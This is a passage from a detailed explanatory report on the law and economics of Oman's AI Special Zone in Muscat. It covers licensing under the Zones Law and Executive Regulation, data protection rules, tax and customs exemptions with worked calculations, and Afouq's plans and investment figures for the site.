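The Executive Regulation can add detail on licences, but it ranks below the Zones Law and can't change the law's definition of an operator. OPAZ's board had approved a draft of the regulation by 1 December 2025, according to Oman News Agency's *OPAZ Board of Directors Approves Regulatory Framework for Al Wadi Al Kabir* (2025), but the final version came out about four months after Afouq announced its licence. A company that wants to rent space in the zone would still need to see Afouq's agreement with OPAZ to know what Afouq can lease and for how long.

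## Which laws apply inside the zone?

An AI company in the zone has to follow almost all the laws that apply elsewhere in Muscat. The exceptions concern tax, customs, land, foreign workers and similar conditions of doing business, and none relaxes a rule on data or AI. The procedures for setting up there come from the Zones Law and the Executive Regulation, which OPAZ issued in September 2026.

### Omani law is the default

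Under Article 2 of the Sultanate of Oman's Zones Law, national law gives way only to the Zones Law itself or to a zone's founding decree. The AI decree makes no exceptions, so a company in the zone can rely only on those in the Zones Law. Apart from the exemptions from income tax and customs duty, these are the main ones:

| Subject | Elsewhere in Oman | In the zone |
|---|---|---|
| State land | the Land Law and a 1981 decree on usufruct apply | OPAZ's board makes the rules |
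| Minimum capital | the Commercial Companies Law or another law may require it | OPAZ's board can waive it |
| Commercial agents | the Commercial Agencies Law applies | the law doesn't apply to enterprises |
| Work permits for foreigners | the Ministry of Labour issues them | OPAZ issues them |
| Nationalisation | possible with fair compensation | banned |

These exceptions would help a warehouse as much as an AI laboratory. Criminal law, copyright, consumer protection and most of the Labour Law still apply in the zone. If a robot injured someone there, the liability rules would be the same as elsewhere in Oman.

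Article 2 also prevents OPAZ and Afouq from exempting a tenant from a national law by regulation or contract, because neither is among the few kinds of document in which the article allows an exception. If the government wanted lighter rules for AI companies in the zone, the Sultan could amend the founding decree, or a national regulator could use any discretion its own law gives it.

Large projects may have another route to legal exemptions. Article 26 lets the Council of Ministers give a strategic project advantages "not stipulated in this law or any other law", which is very broad wording. The examples in the Executive Regulation are mostly financial, but one relaxes a legal duty. According to *«إعفاءات وتملك حر وغرامات 50 ألفًا»* (2026), a summary of the regulation in the Omani newspaper Shabiba, the Council can exempt a strategic project for up to four years from Omanisation quotas,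 which set the minimum share of Omanis that a company must employ. A waiver of data protection or safety rules would be much harder to describe as an "advantage" of the kind intended in Article 26.

### Is the zone a testing ground with lighter rules?

The Oman Observer's opinion column of 4 May 2026 said the zone would offer companies "a more flexible regulatory setup", faster licensing, and a place to build and test products more quickly than usual. The first two claims are partly right. The exceptions in the table make the rules for investors more flexible, and the Executive Regulation later set short deadlines for licences. But companies in Oman's other zones get the same treatment.

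The claim about testing has much less basis in the law. To try a diagnostic tool on patients or a driverless van on public roads, a company in the zone would need the same approvals as one outside it. Afouq could provide workshops or a private yard for robots, which might save a start-up time and rent, but these would only help with tests that were already legal. Drones would be awkward to test, since the site is next to an airport and aviation rules apply there too.

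A regulator can run a regulatory sandbox for companies anywhere in the country, without a special zone. The Central Bank of Oman opened a sandbox for financial technology in December 2020. A sandbox for AI could work the same way, with the zone as one possible site.

The AI zone shares its regulation with every other zone under the Zones Law. A separate set of rules takes more legal work. Oman's International Financial Centre, for example, has its own laws, and on 21 November 2026 it also announced five regulations, according to the Oman Observer's *IFC Oman issues five regulations establishing framework for operations* (2026).

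### Rules on data and AI

Of Oman's national laws, the Personal Data Protection Law (Royal Decree 6/2022) is likely to matter most to an AI company. As issued, it generally requires a company to get a person's express consent before processing their data. For sensitive categories, such as health, genetic and biometric data, the company also needs a permit from MTCIT. A start-up would therefore need a permit before training a model on identifiable patient records, even inside the zone. Fines for unlawfully sending personal data abroad can reach RO500,000 (about $1.3 million).

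As the national regulator for personal data, MTCIT could stop a tenant's project by refusing a permit. This gives it more influence over the zone than its position there suggests. The ministry also wants to fill the zone with start-ups, so it would be both recruiting these companies and deciding what data they can use.

Companies must also follow data-residency rules, which require certain data to stay in the country. Such rules tend to be strictest for government and financial data. They don't necessarily prevent a company from using foreign AI systems; Al Tamimi (2026), in *Omani firms can adopt AI while keeping data at home*, reported that businesses in Oman can use Google's AI tools without breaching these rules.

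The zone's customs status makes no obvious difference to data residency. The Zones Law places each zone outside the "customs territory", but that term matters for the movement of goods and for commercial offices, and a server in the zone is still in Oman. An Omani bank or hospital could presumably use a data centre there and keep its data in the country, which could be a selling point for the zone. The zone would be less attractive to a foreign client that wanted its data to remain under its own country's law, because the Zones Law has no provision for that.

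MTCIT has published a general policy on the safe and ethical use of AI systems. A policy ranks below a law, and it is less clear how far this one binds a private company that doesn't work for the government. Until at least 2025, Oman had no dedicated AI statute and regulated AI through policies and general laws. Any AI law that Oman has passed since then, or passes later, applies in the zone under Article 2 unless the law exempts the zone or the Sultan amends the founding decree. A tenant can't count on today's rules lasting through a long lease.

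### How the Executive Regulation arrived late

OPAZ missed its deadline of 7 April 2026 for the Executive Regulation, though it had at first seemed likely to meet it. Its board approved the draft in late 2025, along with the decisions needed to carry the regulation out, according to Times of Oman's *OPAZ Board of Directors approves regulatory regulation*. The final steps then took more than nine months, when only about four remained before the deadline.

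OPAZ's public account of the regulation does not explain the delay. The change of chairman in January 2026 and the new statute in March may have contributed by requiring lawyers to revise the draft.

The regulation was probably issued on 16 September 2026 or slightly earlier. *Decision 81/2026* (2026), an entry on the legal translation website Decree, has that date, though it could be only the date of the post. Shabiba reported on Sunday 20 September that the regulation was in the new issue of the Official Gazette, and other entries on Decree show that issue 1666 came out that day. The regulation took effect the day after publication, on 21 September, more than five months after the deadline.

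The delay left a gap of 20 weeks between the AI Special Zone's founding decree and the detailed rules. The older rules still applied in the meantime, but OPAZ and its predecessors had written them for the free zones and for Duqm, so it was unclear which, if any, covered a new special economic zone in Muscat. The uncertainty probably did little harm, because the zone had no buildings to rent.

Businesses that were already under OPAZ's authority have up to six months to comply with the regulation. If that period runs from the date the regulation took effect, it ends around 21 March 2027. Afouq may be one of these businesses, since it announced its licence in May.

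### Getting a licence

Anyone setting up a business in the zone needs a licence from OPAZ under Article 6 of the Zones Law. The applicant applies through the "one-stop shop", an electronic system that connects OPAZ with other government bodies. The same system handles land, permits and certificates, so a company should not have to visit each ministry.

The Zones Law left the details to the Executive Regulation, which adds these rules, according to Shabiba:

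- OPAZ has seven working days to decide on a complete application. If it doesn't reply in time, the applicant has the licence.
- The system can issue a licence automatically once software has checked the data, the documents and the other requirements.
- A licence lasts three years, and the company can renew it for further periods of the same length.

The seven days start only once the application is complete, so a dispute over missing documents could make the process take longer. A company that wanted to stay for ten years would have to renew its licence three times. Times of Oman's *Executive Regulations issued for Special Economic Zones and Free Zones Law* (2026) reports that renewals can also be automatic, which should reduce this burden.

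Fast licensing may make it harder to reserve the zone for AI, because the founding decree leaves the screening of applicants to OPAZ. Software can easily check whether an applicant has ticked a box marked "artificial intelligence", but officials would have only seven working days for the harder task of checking whether the company does serious AI work. An ordinary software reseller could probably get in unless OPAZ adds some test, such as a definition of an AI company in the zone's requirements or a screening when it allocates space.

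A strategic project can get a single approval that covers its establishment, operation and management, and takes effect without further steps. To qualify, it must invest at least RO10 million and meet one of several other conditions, such as transferring knowledge and modern technology, using more local content or increasing exports. An AI company could easily argue that it transfers technology, but few start-ups could meet the investment threshold, which is about a tenth of what Afouq and Prime Group projected for the zone's entire first phase. The regulation allows exceptions to the minimum, depending on a project's nature or strategic importance, so a small AI company might still qualify.

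### What could Afouq do in this process?

OPAZ plans to give zone managers "the widest possible scope of executive powers" to complete investors' transactions, according to its announcement of the regulation, published in Times of Oman. OPAZ would remain the regulator.

The announcement distinguishes "Free Zone operators" from "those who manage, operate and develop Special Economic Zones". The second phrase closely follows Article 2 of the AI decree, so the plan should cover Afouq. The distinction also supports the narrow reading of "operator" in the Zones Law, under which Afouq is not an operator.

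Any new powers would have to stay within the law and the manager's agreement with OPAZ. If Afouq began to process applications, it would have a conflict of interest. Its income would presumably depend on filling the zone, and a strict test of what counts as an AI company would leave it with fewer possible tenants.

### Land and the deadline for starting work

Article 10 requires OPAZ to show investors the available land and buildings so they can choose. The investor then applies for a plot or building through the one-stop shop and receives it under a lease or a usufruct. OPAZ's memorandum says the offer can include ready-made property, such as warehouses, as well as empty land. The site covers about ten hectares, so most AI companies would probably rent part of a building. Afouq still has to construct the buildings and doesn't expect to start before the last quarter of 2027.

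A company that gets its licence too early could lose it. Under Article 11, the licence counts as cancelled if the company doesn't begin its activity according to a timetable approved by OPAZ. The rule is meant to stop investors from leaving land idle, but in Muscat a company is more likely to start late because Afouq hasn't finished the building. A licence issued in December 2026 would expire in December 2029, only about two years after construction is due to begin.

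OPAZ can give a late company more time if the company has good reasons, and a delay by the developer should be one of the stronger ones. But the company has no automatic right to an extension, so a careful tenant would ask OPAZ to start the timetable on the day the tenant receives usable space.

It is also unclear whether a late company would get the warning, hearing and grace period that Article 32 normally requires before OPAZ cancels a licence. Article 11 treats the company's licence as already cancelled, so OPAZ may not have to take these steps. OPAZ could avoid the problem by sending a warning in every case.

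Under Article 17, a company that loses its licence has to return its land and remove its buildings and equipment at its own cost, unless OPAZ decides to keep them. A start-up in a rented office might need only a few vans to move out, but the owner of a data centre could have to dismantle cooling systems, power equipment and the building itself.

### Hiring foreign staff

Oman has few specialised AI companies, so tenants will probably want to bring in engineers from abroad. Article 13 makes OPAZ responsible for their work permits and gives it five working days to decide on each application. If OPAZ misses the deadline, the permit is granted automatically. OPAZ must give reasons for any refusal.

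Besides a work permit, a foreign engineer needs an entry visa and a residence permit, which the passport service issues. The Zones Law sets no deadline for these, so a company could have permission to employ someone within a week and still wait for them to enter the country. Foreign investors can also get residency for themselves, their spouses, parents and children.

Omanisation quotas still apply to companies without an exemption, and could seriously constrain a small AI company whose founders and first engineers are all foreign. Article 37 may help a little. It lets businesses in the zones lend or transfer workers to each other under rules made by OPAZ's board, so two start-ups could share a specialist whom neither could afford full-time.

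### Records and penalties

Each company has to give OPAZ the records, documents and data that the Executive Regulation requires, and to keep its records for at least ten years. OPAZ must keep a register for each zone that lists every company's licences, incentives and penalties. According to OPAZ's memorandum, the information lets OPAZ judge a zone by performance indicators. OPAZ could use it to count the AI companies that have come to Muscat and the people they employ.

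Article 16 does not define "data" or exclude any kind of data. In context, it almost certainly means information about the business, such as its staff or investment. An AI company might still want confirmation that OPAZ could not ask for its training data or its customers' files. The regulation requires the one-stop shop to protect the confidentiality of investors' information, which should offer some reassurance.

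OPAZ can punish violations without going to court. The regulation allows fines of up to RO50,000 (about $130,000) for each violation and doubles them for repeat offences. OPAZ can also suspend a company's licence for up to six months or cancel it, end the company's right to its land, or ban the company from investing in the zone for up to three years. These penalties are for breaking the zone's own rules. A company that misused personal data would face the national penalties as well.

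### Customs and passport offices

Articles 18 and 22 of the Zones Law require every special economic zone to have a customs directorate and a passport branch, which the Inspector General of Police and Customs, who heads the Royal Oman Police, must set up. OPAZ's board must also work with the police to issue a customs system, including procedures for inspecting goods quickly and testing samples in one place.

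Neither office is likely to be open in the AI Special Zone yet, because construction has not begun and there are no companies to serve. The law sets no deadline for opening them, so not having them yet does not break it.

These requirements make more sense for Duqm or Dhahirah than for a site the size of a business park. Muscat International Airport, a short drive away, already has customs and passport officers, and it would be sensible to let them serve the zone, perhaps with a small counter on site. Articles 18 and 22 both require the offices to be "in the special economic zone", but the law sets no minimum size, so the Inspector General could probably comply by opening a very small branch.

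Customs rules would matter far more to a robot maker than to a software company, which delivers its product over the internet and may never need to deal with customs officers. The robot maker would deal with them constantly, because anything it sold elsewhere in Oman would have to cross from the zone into the customs territory. It could send a prototype to a workshop in the city for repair and bring it back under the rules for temporary movement in Article 14. It could import servers or machinery duty-free for its own use, but could then sell them in Muscat only if OPAZ agreed and it paid the duty.

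Two provisions could change these arrangements later. Article 20 lets OPAZ set aside part of the zone as customs territory, for companies that want the location and are willing to give up the zone's benefits. Article 21 allows a free zone with its own operator and customs gates inside a special economic zone, but only the Sultan can create one, by another royal decree. Dividing the Muscat site probably wouldn't be worth the trouble because it is so small.

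## What do companies in the zone gain, and how much is it worth?

The largest benefit for a company in the zone is a ten-year exemption from income tax. Oman's standard corporate rate is 15%, so the exemption is valuable to a company with steady profits, but a start-up could make losses for most of the ten years and save very little. Most of the other privileges are either also available elsewhere in Oman or help factories more than AI companies.

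Nearly all the privileges are in Articles 26 to 41 of the Zones Law, and Articles 8 and 9 add two more. These are the main ones:

| Article | In the zone | Elsewhere in Oman |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | full foreign ownership | allowed in most sectors |
| 9 | OPAZ's board can waive minimum capital | the minimum depends on the type of company |
| 26 | extra privileges for strategic projects | the foreign investment law has its own category of strategic project |
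| 27 | no income tax for 10 years, renewable twice for some activities | 15% tax, with a 5-year exemption for manufacturers |
| 28–29 | no customs duty on equipment, materials or exports | usually 5% on imports, but most computers are duty-free |
| 30 | land by lease or usufruct, on terms set by OPAZ's board | general land law |
| 31–32 | no nationalisation, and seizure only by court order, except for tax debts | nationalisation possible with fair compensation |
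| 33 | free transfer of profits abroad | also free |
| 40 | residency for foreign investors and close family | separate residency schemes for investors |

### How long does the tax exemption last?

Article 27 of Oman's Zones Law exempts a company from "all types of taxes imposed by the Income Tax Law" for ten years from when it starts its activity. If the activity is "of a special nature", the company can renew the exemption twice, for a total of 30 years.

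The law doesn't define activities of a "special nature". OPAZ's memorandum describes them as offering high added value and contributing to innovation, and leaves the details to the Executive Regulation. According to Shabiba, the regulation's list includes AI technologies, data centres and advanced technology industries, so AI companies qualify in principle. Chip and robot makers probably count as advanced technology.

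The regulation covers AI as well as heavy manufacturing, renewable energy, green hydrogen, port logistics, food security, medicines, biotechnology and recycling. *Tax exemptions for industries in Oman zones* (Prabhu, 2026) describes this as a "broad range" of activities. The list applies in every zone, not only in Muscat.

A company can't count on the full 30 years when it first invests, because the Minister of Finance has to grant each exemption by decision. According to OPAZ's memorandum, the law should link tax exemptions to benefits such as new jobs, more local content and high value-added projects. The minister might therefore refuse to renew the exemption of a company that had hired few Omanis, even if it worked in AI.

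The older zones offered more certainty because their exemptions were longer. Existing companies in Duqm, Salalah and Al Mazunah have exemptions of 30 years, and those in Sohar have 25, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). They keep these terms under the new law, but newcomers start with ten years. The change matters most to owners of data centres, whose buildings might last for decades. It matters less to software start-ups, many of which will have closed, changed their business or found a buyer within ten years.

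The exemption is still much better than what the rest of Oman offers. Outside the zones, only manufacturers can get a new income tax exemption, and it lasts five years with no renewal, according to PwC's *Tax credits and incentives*. So a software company elsewhere in Muscat gets none. A robot maker could get five years, so the zone would add only five more, plus any renewals.

Exempt companies still have to file tax returns. OPAZ's memorandum says this requirement is meant to meet international standards and collect accurate data on how the companies perform. The returns should also help the Tax Authority notice when a group with offices inside and outside the zone shifts profits to the exempt office.

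### Which businesses are excluded?

Article 27 denies the exemption to:

- banks and other financial institutions
- insurance and reinsurance companies
- companies that provide telecommunication services
- construction companies
- land and sea transport companies.

OPAZ's memorandum explains the exclusions by "the nature of their cross-border activities". That is an odd description of a building contractor's work, unless the border is the edge of the zone. The concern may be that these companies could rent an office in the zone, do most of their work outside it and undercut competitors that pay tax.

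AI companies could do the same. Article 27 does not require a company to export or to earn its income inside the zone. A company there could sell software to Omani banks and ministries without paying income tax, while a competitor outside the zone paid 15%.

A data centre is probably eligible for the exemption. The Executive Regulation lists data centres among the activities for which it can be renewed, which would make little sense if OPAZ regarded them all as telecoms companies.

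A cloud provider, which rents out computing power and software over the internet, is slightly less certain to be exempt. It depends on telecoms networks to reach its customers, but so does every online business. It mostly sells the use of computers, so it would probably qualify as a data centre or an AI business. The risk is greater if it also sells network connections, such as private lines between a customer's office and its servers. Article 27 excludes the whole enterprise and not just its telecoms income, so a provider with even a small network business could lose its exemption on everything else. It would be safer to put the network business in a separate company.

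For the same reason, a telecoms operator that wanted to open an AI data centre in the zone would need a separate company. What counts as a telecommunication service could also change, because the Tax Authority may look to Oman's new telecommunications law for a definition.

The other exclusions may apply to some AI companies. A company that sells credit-scoring software to banks should get the exemption, but one that makes loans itself probably counts as a financial institution. A developer of driverless trucks should qualify if it sells the technology, but probably not if it runs a delivery service. A drone delivery company might qualify, because the exclusions cover land and sea transport but not air.

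### A worked example

Suppose that an AI company in the zone makes a taxable profit of RO2 million (about $5.2 million) every year. At the standard rate, it would save

$$\text{RO }2{,}000{,}000 \times 15\% = \text{RO }300{,}000$$

a year, or RO3 million over ten years.

Most start-ups don't make a profit immediately, but the ten years run from the start of the company's activity, not from its first profit. If it breaks even for four years and then earns RO2 million a year, it saves tax only in years five to ten, for a total of RO1.8 million.

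The delay costs even more after discounting, because RO300,000 in eight years is worth less than RO300,000 today. The last column below discounts each year's saving at an illustrative 8%. Investors in a risky start-up would normally use a higher rate, which would make the later savings worth even less.

| Length of exemption | First profitable year | Total tax saved | Value today at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
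| 10 years | year 1 | RO3.0 million | RO2.0 million |
| 10 years | year 5 | RO1.8 million | RO1.0 million |
| 30 years | year 1 | RO9.0 million | RO3.4 million |
| 30 years | year 5 | RO7.8 million | RO2.4 million |

For a company that is slow to make a profit, the renewals are worth more than the original exemption. They raise the exemption's present value from RO1.0 million to RO2.4 million, but the company gets the extra RO1.4 million only if the Minister of Finance agrees to renew.

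Even the RO1.8 million may be too high for a typical start-up. Companies outside the zone can carry losses forward for five years and deduct them from later profits. Suppose the company loses RO1 million a year for its first four years. Outside the zone, it could deduct that RO4 million from its profits in years five and six, so it would owe no tax until year seven. The exemption would then save it only four years of tax, or RO1.2 million.

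The result also depends on what counts as the company's start. The law refers to the date a company begins to practise its activity, while *Oman issues law for special economic zones and free zones* (2025), by the accounting firm KPMG, refers to the date of "commercial operations". For a shop, these are the same day. An AI company might spend three years on research before its first sale, and KPMG's wording suggests that the ten years would start with that sale. But if the company is licensed for research or software development, it arguably starts its activity on the first day of work. A company should settle this in writing before it begins, since each profitable year is worth RO300,000 in this example.

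It can't simply put off starting, because it could lose its licence.

### Why large multinationals may save much less

Royal Decree 70/2024 has imposed a minimum tax on large multinational groups in Oman since 1 January 2025. It applies to groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million in two or more of the previous four years. If such a group pays less than 15% tax on its profits in Oman, a top-up tax makes up the difference. The standard corporate rate is also 15%, so the top-up tax can cancel most or all of the benefit of the zone's exemption.

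The exemption in the Zones Law doesn't cover the top-up tax, because Article 27 refers only to taxes under the Income Tax Law and the top-up tax has its own law. The Council of Ministers might be able to waive it for a strategic project under Article 26, but that would probably achieve little. Under the international system negotiated at the OECD, if Oman didn't collect the tax, another country where the multinational operates often could.

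Under an agreement reached in January 2026, groups with a US parent can avoid the top-up taxes that other countries charge on their foreign profits. The agreement left domestic top-up taxes in place, so a large American technology company would still have to pay Oman's.

The tax doesn't fall on all of a group's profit. The OECD's model rules, on which Oman based its law, leave out an amount for real activity in the country. In the long run this is 5% of payroll plus 5% of the value of tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, and the percentages are higher until 2033. For a group whose only business in Oman is an exempt company in the zone, the calculation is roughly

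$$\text{top-up tax} = 15\% \times \big(\text{profit} - 5\% \times (\text{payroll} + \text{tangible assets})\big).$$

The effect depends heavily on the type of company. Each of these three subsidiaries makes a profit of RO2 million and would owe RO300,000 a year without the exemption:

| Subsidiary | Payroll | Tangible assets | Top-up tax | Saving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | RO1 million | RO0.2 million | RO291,000 | RO9,000 |
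| Data centre | RO0.5 million | RO20 million | RO146,250 | RO153,750 |
| Larger data centre | RO0.5 million | RO40 million | none | RO300,000 |

The software company loses 97% of its saving, and the larger data centre loses nothing. A data centre with low profits and expensive equipment can still benefit from the exemption, even if it belongs to one of the world's largest companies. Its advantage shrinks as the equipment loses value. Servers lose value quickly, so the owner would have to keep investing to preserve the advantage.

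If the group has other businesses in Oman, the calculation combines them, so tax paid by a company outside the zone can reduce the top-up. Under the model rules, a group can also avoid the top-up if its average revenue in the country is below €10 million and its average profit there is below €1 million (roughly RO450,000). A multinational with a small research office in the zone could therefore keep its full exemption, but that would save it less than RO70,000 a year.

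Start-ups are far below the €750 million threshold, so the top-up tax won't affect them unless a large group buys them. The exemption may then be worth much less to the buyer than to the founders, so a careful buyer would lower its offer.

### Other taxes that a company may still face

When a company in Oman pays royalties or software licence fees to a foreign company with no taxable presence in the country, it generally has to withhold 10% for the Tax Authority. This matters to AI start-ups, which often depend on foreign software. Article 27 probably doesn't remove this tax, even though the Income Tax Law imposes it, because the tax falls on the foreign recipient and the company in the zone only collects it. The supplier may still demand its full price, leaving the company in the zone to bear the tax. On licence fees of RO200,000 a year, that would cost it at least RO20,000, unless a tax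 treaty lowers the rate.

Oman's International Financial Centre has a clearer rule. It exempts the royalties, service fees and management fees that foreign companies earn from businesses in the centre, according to EY (2026). Its exemptions can last up to 50 years. An AI company that sells mainly to the financial industry might do better there, if its business is on the centre's list of eligible activities.

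The zone's tax exemption doesn't cover employees. Oman plans to introduce a personal income tax in January 2028, at 5% on income above RO42,000 a year. An engineer in the zone earning RO60,000 a year would pay about RO900. That is small by international standards, but few of the first tenants are likely to move in before the tax begins.

### Is the zone exempt from VAT?

Supplies in the zone probably don't qualify for zero-rated value added tax (VAT) yet. Oman's VAT is 5%, and the VAT Law sets a zero rate for supplies in a "special zone", but the AI Special Zone doesn't automatically count as one despite its name. In April 2021, OPAZ announced that Duqm and the free zones at Salalah, Sohar and Al Mazunah had this status under the VAT regulations, according to the Oman Observer's *Oman’s free zones classified as ‘Special Zones’, zero-rated for Value-Added Tax* (2021). There seems to have been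 no such announcement for the AI zone.

The founding decree doesn't settle the zone's VAT treatment, because the Zones Law's incentives don't include VAT relief. By contrast, the financial centre's incentives expressly give it special-zone status for VAT. PwC's *Royal Decrees strengthen investment cooperation and establish Oman’s AI Special Zone* (2026) advised businesses to watch for further decisions on how the AI zone's incentives would work in practice, and the zone appears to need one on VAT.

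Most companies would gain only a little from the zero rate, mainly in cash flow, because a company registered for VAT can normally reclaim what it pays on its purchases. Without it, a company that spent RO1 million on fitting out an office would have to pay RO50,000 in VAT and wait for the refund. A tiny start-up that isn't registered would gain more, since it can't reclaim the tax.

### What is the customs exemption worth?

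Companies pay no customs duty on the machinery, equipment, spare parts and materials they need to set up and operate (Article 28), or on products they export from the zone (Article 29).

The customs duty exemption adds little for an AI company's most expensive equipment. Oman has joined the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement, whose members charge no duty on computers and many of their components, so most servers and their AI processors should already enter any part of the country duty-free.

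The exemption is more useful for goods other than servers. Gulf countries usually charge a 5% duty on imports, which can apply to generators, cooling equipment, cables and building materials. If a data centre cost RO10 million, with RO7 million spent on servers and RO3 million on imported equipment that would normally incur the duty, the exemption would save RO150,000, or 1.5% of the total cost.

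For a company that sells only software, the import duty exemption would cover little more than office equipment. A robot maker would gain more because it would keep importing motors, sensors and metal parts. However, manufacturers outside the zone can also apply for duty relief on machinery and raw materials, so the exemption may not be a reason for them to move there.

### Ownership, capital and profits

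Article 8 lets foreigners own all of a company in the zone, but they can usually do this elsewhere in Oman too. The Foreign Capital Investment Law of 2019 opened most of the economy to full foreign ownership. Oman reserves some activities for its citizens, but these are mostly small trades and local services, so a foreign software company should have no difficulty opening in another part of Muscat.

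The waiver of minimum capital in Article 9 is also less generous than it sounds, because OPAZ's board decides whether to grant it. According to OPAZ's memorandum, the board would consider an investment's strategic importance, and OPAZ would still check that the investor had enough money to carry out the project. The waiver would help joint-stock companies most, since the law requires them to have far more capital than the simpler types of company that most start-ups choose.

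Article 33 lets companies send profits and the proceeds of a sale or liquidation abroad without restrictions. Oman already allows this for foreign investors in general, and the rial's peg to the dollar reduces the risk of exchange-rate losses. The article might still reassure a foreign investor who worries that Oman would restrict transfers in a crisis.

The protection of property is a stronger addition. Article 31 bans nationalisation outright, and the state needs a court ruling to freeze or confiscate a company's property, except when it is collecting tax debts. An exempt company will have few of these debts, but a multinational disputing the top-up tax could have a large one. A later law could also repeal the ban on nationalisation.

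Residency under Article 40 could matter a lot to a foreign founder with little money. Oman has other residency schemes for investors, but they generally require a large investment. If the zone's conditions are easier to meet, a founder could move to Muscat with a partner and children long before the company was worth much.

Faster permits may be worth more to some companies than any of these privileges. *From hydrocarbons to algorithms*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, argues that the five-day limit for work permits is easy to underrate because delays are expensive for makers of AI hardware. The company in the worked example makes a profit of about RO167,000 a month, and the tax exemption saves it RO25,000 of that. If quicker permits let it open a month earlier, the extra month's profit would be worth more than six months of the exemption. The gain would be smaller if its engineers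 still had to wait for visas.

### What can a strategic project get?

The most generous privileges are for strategic projects, which must normally invest at least RO10 million. The Council of Ministers can exempt such a project from rent for up to ten years and from some or all government fees. These benefits would be especially useful to a large multinational, because the top-up tax wouldn't cancel them. A group that saved RO100,000 in rent would add that much to its profit and pay at most RO15,000 of it in top-up tax.

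The rent exemption could be difficult to apply in the AI zone. It covers the rent or usufruct fee for a project's land and buildings, which is simple enough when OPAZ is the landlord. But most tenants in Muscat will probably rent from Afouq, a private company that has to recover the cost of its buildings. The government could hardly make Afouq forgo rent for ten years, so it would have to compensate Afouq, lower what Afouq pays for the land, or lease a plot to the project directly.

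The ten years start when the project begins operating, which is better for the company than starting when it signs the lease. But the company may have to pay rent during construction, when the project has no income. A company that took two years to build a data centre would need to ask whether the Council could waive the rent for those years as well.

Whether a tenant takes a lease or a usufruct also affects how easily it can borrow. A company building a data centre would want a usufruct, because a bank could accept it as security for a loan. The choice would matter little to a start-up renting two rooms.

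## What will be built, and when?

Afouq plans a technology campus with offices, laboratories and a data centre on about ten hectares of land beside Muscat International Airport. It expects the project to attract about RO106 million ($275 million) over three phases. It does not seem to have signed a tenant, and it does not expect to start building until the last quarter of 2027.

### Ten hectares in Seeb

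The zone covers about 104,000 square metres, or nearly 15 football pitches, in Seeb, a coastal district of Muscat Governorate. A single steel plant planned at Duqm, one of Oman's larger zones, has a slightly larger plot of 107,000 square metres, according to *Promising Investment Opportunities* (2026), the July issue of OPAZ's quarterly magazine.

OPAZ's chairman, Qais Al Yousef, gave the area and the exact location on 1 May 2026, the day after the decree, in a statement carried by the Oman Observer. The July magazine only repeated what he had said about the site, although Prabhu later described the magazine as the first official indication of it. The Oman Observer had already named the district, Seeb, in September 2025.

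Al Yousef said the location would connect the zone to existing infrastructure and logistics services. The airport has its own free zone, which specialises in urgent air freight such as medicines and online orders. A robot maker in the AI zone could get parts quickly through the free zone, while a software company would benefit mainly from being close to the terminal.

Judging by the total area, Afouq must run the whole zone, not just a "section", the word the Oman Observer used in May. OPAZ's figure for the entire zone almost matches the roughly 105,000 square metres in Afouq's licence, and the difference must be due to rounding. The map in the Official Gazette's *مرسوم سلطاني رقم 2026/50 بإنشاء منطقة الذكاء الاصطناعي الخاصة في محافظة مسقط* (2026) shows three blocks, which would average about 35,000 square metres each, so Afouq's plot is far too large to be just one of them.

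The word "section" is probably left over from the 2025 plan for a larger development. The zone created by the decree has no room for the rest of that development. Article 1 defines the zone by the attached map, so the Sultan would probably have to issue another decree to enlarge it.

### Laboratories, offices and a data centre

In August, Afouq's chairperson, Siham Al Harthy, listed these facilities, according to the Oman Observer:

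- business incubators and accelerators, which give young companies space, advice and contacts
- laboratories for robotics and for building prototypes
- "industrial automation hubs"
- a research and application centre
- a data centre and cloud computing infrastructure
- space for training and events.

OPAZ's list in July also included incubators, laboratories and training centres, and it added co-working offices, logistics services and community spaces. It did not include a data centre, although Manal Al Abri, OPAZ's director of investment contracts, named data centres as an industry the zone should attract. OPAZ may expect a tenant to build one, while Afouq may intend to provide one for everybody. The difference affects who pays for the most expensive equipment on the site.

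The zone is targeting many industries for a ten-hectare site. OPAZ's "strategic focus areas" are AI, chip design, connected devices (the Internet of Things), cybersecurity, quantum and high-performance computing, and space applications. Al Abri added robotics and data centres. Afouq's list was shorter in May, when Al Harthy mentioned semiconductors, quantum computing and cybersecurity.

Chip design is much more realistic for the zone than chip manufacturing. Designers need offices, expensive software and access to computers, all of which would fit on the site. A factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars, many times the zone's budget. Officials have often said only "semiconductors", which could mean either, but OPAZ's more detailed list refers to design.

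Quantum computing is a stranger choice because the plot is beside an airport, and many quantum machines are sensitive to vibration and electromagnetic interference. Programmers could still work on quantum software there, as they can anywhere.

### Who has committed the RO106 million?

The Oman Observer reported in August that the zone will attract an estimated RO106 million. It did not report how much Afouq itself will spend, and the total could include what tenants spend on their own offices and equipment.

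At the launch in 2025, Afouq and Prime Group projected an investment of RO100 million for the first phase alone. The figure is now RO106 million for all three phases. The land area is almost the same, so the investment per square metre has stayed at about RO1,000. The simplest explanation is that Afouq divided the old first phase into three and dropped the later phases.

Semafor wrote in September 2025 that Omani and Egyptian investors "are pouring" $265 million into the zone, which implies that the money was committed. The Oman Observer reported the same month only that the partnership "envisages" such a sum. Neither report identified a loan, a shareholder's contribution or a state budget. Afouq was still seeking funds from partners in August 2026, which suggests that it had not yet secured all the money.

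Neither Afouq nor OPAZ seems to have announced a construction contract or a loan agreement for the Muscat zone. OPAZ has published more evidence of progress at the special economic zone in Dhahirah, where it signed contracts with named builders for a dry port (an inland cargo terminal) and a complex of administrative and commercial buildings, at a total cost of RO73.9 million. It had already reported that an earlier package of roads and drainage there was more than 22% complete.

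### What could RO106 million build?

Spread over the whole site, the investment comes to

$$\frac{\text{RO }106{,}000{,}000}{104{,}000\ \text{m}^2} \approx \text{RO }1{,}020 \text{ per m}^2,$$

or about $2,640. This is high for an Omani zone. In October 2026, Oman signed 28 investment agreements worth just over RO304 million for more than 2 million square metres, according to Arab News' *Oman signs $790m in investment deals across industrial zones* (2026). That works out at roughly RO150 per square metre. OPAZ's magazine has enough detail on several individual projects to compare them with the AI zone:

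| Project | Planned investment | Land | Investment per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicle and battery plant, Duqm | RO96.2 million | 896,000 m² | RO107 |
| Battery materials plant, Salalah | RO35 million | 186,000 m² | RO188 |
| Steel plant, Duqm | RO41 million | 107,000 m² | RO383 |
| Two hotels and a shopping mall, Duqm | RO184.5 million | 200,000 m² | RO923 |
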